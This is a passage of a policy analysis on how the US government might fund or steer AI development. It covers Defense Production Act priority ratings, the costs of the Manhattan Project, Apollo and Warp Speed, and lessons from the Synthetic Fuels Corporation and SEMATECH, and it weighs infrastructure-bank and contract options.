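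The Code of Federal Regulations sets out two ratings. DO orders take preference over unrated ones, and DX orders take preference over both. The Department of Defense (2022) puts a DO rating on the vast majority of its contracts, and only the defence secretary can approve its use of DX. If the secretary approved DX for AI, an order for chips would work as follows:

1. The contracting agency writes the rating and a delivery date on the order, and an authorised official signs it. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
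2. The chip company has ten working days to accept or reject the order. It cannot refuse because it has promised the same chips to a customer with a lower rating or none. If it cannot meet the date, it must offer the earliest one it can.
3. If necessary, the company delays other orders, even if it is already making the goods. It may not charge the government more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order.
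4. The company puts the same rating on its orders for parts, and its suppliers do likewise.
5. If two accepted DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first. If the dates are the same, the company fills the one it received first.

A maker of transformers or gas turbines would follow the same steps. Electricity itself falls under the Energy Department, which has a parallel system.

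These rules determine who gets scarce goods first, but do not increase the supply. A supplier needs separate permission to use a rating to expand its own factory. Trump's use of the act's funds in October to raise fuel production met a similar limit. An adviser to Gulf Oil told CBS News that there was "no slack in U.S. refining" (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production*). For chips, the problem is partly jurisdiction, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and American priority orders do not bind its factories in Taiwan. Under such an order, Nvidia would have to give the government chips it was about to receive, but it could not force TSMC to make more.

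Two exceptions would also weaken a plan to stop rival developers by buying up their computing power. A buyer may not use a rated order to get more than it needs. A company may also refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. Cloud providers could seldom rely on this exception because they rent out their computers, but a developer that had kept a training cluster to itself might be able to use it.

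The 2022 list of DX programmes includes the Trident missile submarines, the Minuteman III missile and its replacement, missile defence, the B-2 bomber and the president's aircraft. With the same rating, AI would compete with these on equal terms for any shared parts and go ahead of almost everything else the military buys. However, most of the other customers for advanced chips are AI and cloud companies, so a DX rating would mainly move chips from one American developer to another, or to the government.

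The rating also works best when few programmes have it. During the Second World War, agencies gave so many orders high ratings that the ratings no longer determined which orders were filled first, and officials had to allocate steel, copper and aluminium directly.

Congress may make the power harder to use. A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A president who wanted a DX rating for AGI would then have to declare an emergency first. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse after the Korean War (Congressional Research Service, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*).

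### What the crash programmes cost

The totals below are approximate, and the conversions to 2026 dollars use consumer prices.

| Programme | Total at the time | Peak year at the time | Total in 2026 dollars | Peak year in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $0.9 billion (1944) | $40 billion | $18 billion |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | $3.0 billion (1966) | $200 billion | $30 billion |
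| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | $18 billion | Most of the total (2020) | $23 billion | Most of the total |

Broader counts of Apollo, which add facilities and overheads, come to about $26 billion at the time, or some $260 billion today.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, more than twice the cost of all three programmes together. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, slightly more than all of Apollo on the narrower count. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and only part of the AI spending goes to training new models.

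The economy is also much larger than it was in the 1960s, so 0.4% of national output, the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peaks, would be roughly $125 billion in 2026. Committing the same share to AGI would fund a very large programme, but its budget would still be about a sixth of what these four companies plan to spend this year.

### What $10 billion or $50 billion a year would buy

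Suppose a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs $50 billion, including the chips. Recent industry estimates range from about $35 billion to $60 billion. If each Nvidia Blackwell chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, or 10^15 if developers achieve 40% of that in practice.

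| | $10 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added each year | 0.2 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Chips | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Operations in a 90-day training run | 8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Share of the four companies' 2026 spending | 1.4% | 7% |

These figures leave out staff, electricity and the years needed for construction. At $60 billion a gigawatt, the smaller budget would buy 17% less capacity.

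$10 billion would give the government a serious laboratory. Its chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, passing the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Officials could test dangerous ideas in isolation, train their own model, and learn enough to recognise a weak proposal from a contractor. With $50 billion a year they could attempt much larger models, though they would have to recruit researchers from companies that can pay far more than a federal salary.

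Neither budget would give the government much power over firms already spending more. If the government spent all $50 billion with Microsoft, that would be 29% of the company's planned 2026 investment, and Microsoft would probably accept some unwelcome conditions to keep the order. If the government split the money among the four companies, they could turn it down much more easily. The companies are also not currently held back by a lack of money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

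Federal credit would be worth far more to the four big technology companies if lenders became nervous, and the companies might accept inspections or limits on training to get it. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* calculates that the companies' operations produced $498 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, and that they spent $496.7 billion of it on property and equipment. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow.

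### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress has tried using federal credit to build a strategic industry before. In June 1980, after the Iranian revolution drove up oil prices, it created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal, oil shale and tar sands. The law set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Congress initially provided about $20 billion for synthetic fuels and planned for another $68 billion later. The corporation could offer loans, guarantee a project's debts or promise a minimum price for its fuel.

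The price refiners paid for imported crude oil fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to $14 in 1986, and companies abandoned projects that had made sense only while oil was expensive. In May 1982 Exxon cancelled a shale project in Colorado, putting more than 2,000 people out of work. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation also faced accusations of conflicts of interest, and in 1984 resignations left its board without a quorum for months. Congress took back billions of dollars from the corporation that year, ended its power to make new awards in December 1985 and closed it in April 1986.

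The U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation supported only a handful of projects, and synthetic fuel production never came near the 1987 target. The corporation promised up to $120 million in price support to one project, the Cool Water plant in California, which did show that a power station could run cleanly on gas made from coal.

The price guarantees cost the Treasury little when a project failed to produce fuel, because the government paid only for output. A loan guarantee was riskier. The Energy Department had separately guaranteed the debt of the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. When the plant's owners abandoned it in 1985, the department had to cover about $1.5 billion. It sold the plant three years later for $85 million and a share of future profits.

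The law mistakenly based the corporation's targets on a forecast that oil would stay expensive, and the corporation's managers had no authority to decide that the country no longer needed the fuel. An AGI programme with a fixed computing target could go wrong in the same way if developers found a method that needed far fewer chips. The corporation's slowness helped, because it had committed only a small part of its money when the forecast proved wrong.

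### SEMATECH

Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese chipmakers overtook their American rivals in the mid-1980s. The Defense Department, which worried about depending on foreign suppliers, paid about $100 million a year, and the members together paid about the same. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

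SEMATECH's members first planned to work together on better ways of manufacturing chips, but they did not want to share their best methods with competitors. They turned instead to the companies that supplied their machines, from which they all wanted the same thing. SEMATECH paid for improvements to equipment and agreed common standards, so a supplier no longer had to meet 14 customers' separate requirements. In 1993 it announced that it could make chips with features of 0.35 micrometres using only American equipment, which had been one of its main goals. The United States regained the largest share of world chip sales the same year. SEMATECH gave up federal money in 1996, after receiving more than $800 million, and continued to operate.

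Economists disagree about how much credit SEMATECH deserves for the American chip industry's recovery. During the same years, the US government pressed Japan into a trade agreement on chips, Korean firms took business from Japanese memory makers, and Intel prospered by selling processors for personal computers. Those changes might have restored the American lead without SEMATECH. Smaller chipmakers complained that the government was subsidising their largest competitors, and three of SEMATECH's members had left by 1993.

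In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that membership reduced their total research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year. This suggests the companies were sharing work that each had previously paid for alone, which is a gain. But if membership saved them that much, they had good reason to pay for it themselves, and after 1996 they did. Defenders of the subsidy can reply that rivals who distrusted each other might never have founded the consortium without a public partner, even though they were willing to fund it once it was established.

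The Pentagon paid $100 million a year for influence over a shared research plan, but it could not tell Intel which chips to make. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement for work on preventing theft, testing models or controlling them, since each company would benefit if the others did better at these things. They would be much less willing to pool techniques that make their models more capable.

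### The bank and the contracts

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed an infrastructure bank that could be modelled on the Export-Import Bank, on the government's development finance agency or on a sovereign wealth fund, but suggested no sums. If officials expected to lose 10% on their loans, an appropriation of $5 billion could support $50 billion of lending. The bank could influence data centres for far less than the cost of building them by making its loans conditional on inspections, staff clearances or computing time reserved for safety tests.

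However, the bank would have the most influence over the borrowers that needed it most, and the richest developers could decline its loans. Its collateral would also be poor, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas the Great Plains plant still makes gas four decades after its owners abandoned it. Once the bank had lent money, it would need the borrower to earn enough to repay it. If the same officials could also stop a training run for safety reasons, they would put their own loans at risk by doing so. The Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate created a similar conflict.

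Political favouritism would be another danger. In October a Roll Call headline described Defense Production Act funds as "steered to GOP-backed energy projects". Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two limits give Congress some protection against misuse. The fund may carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money a year, and purchases or subsidies above $50 million to fill an industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. An infrastructure bank would probably ask for exemptions from such limits, since a single AI data centre can cost many times more.

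The contract route that Commissioner Michael Kuiken described to Axios avoids the repayment problem and could start with existing agencies. It would work for things officials can specify, such as a secure data centre or a set of tests. To control training, they could write a contract that required the company to get approval before starting a run above a certain size. A company that wanted the money enough would sign, but its competitors could train without restriction, and the contractor could leave when the agreement ended. A licensing law would bind all the companies for far less money. A regulator as large as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would cost about $1 billion a year, which a fee of 0.14% of the four companies' planned 2026 investment would cover.
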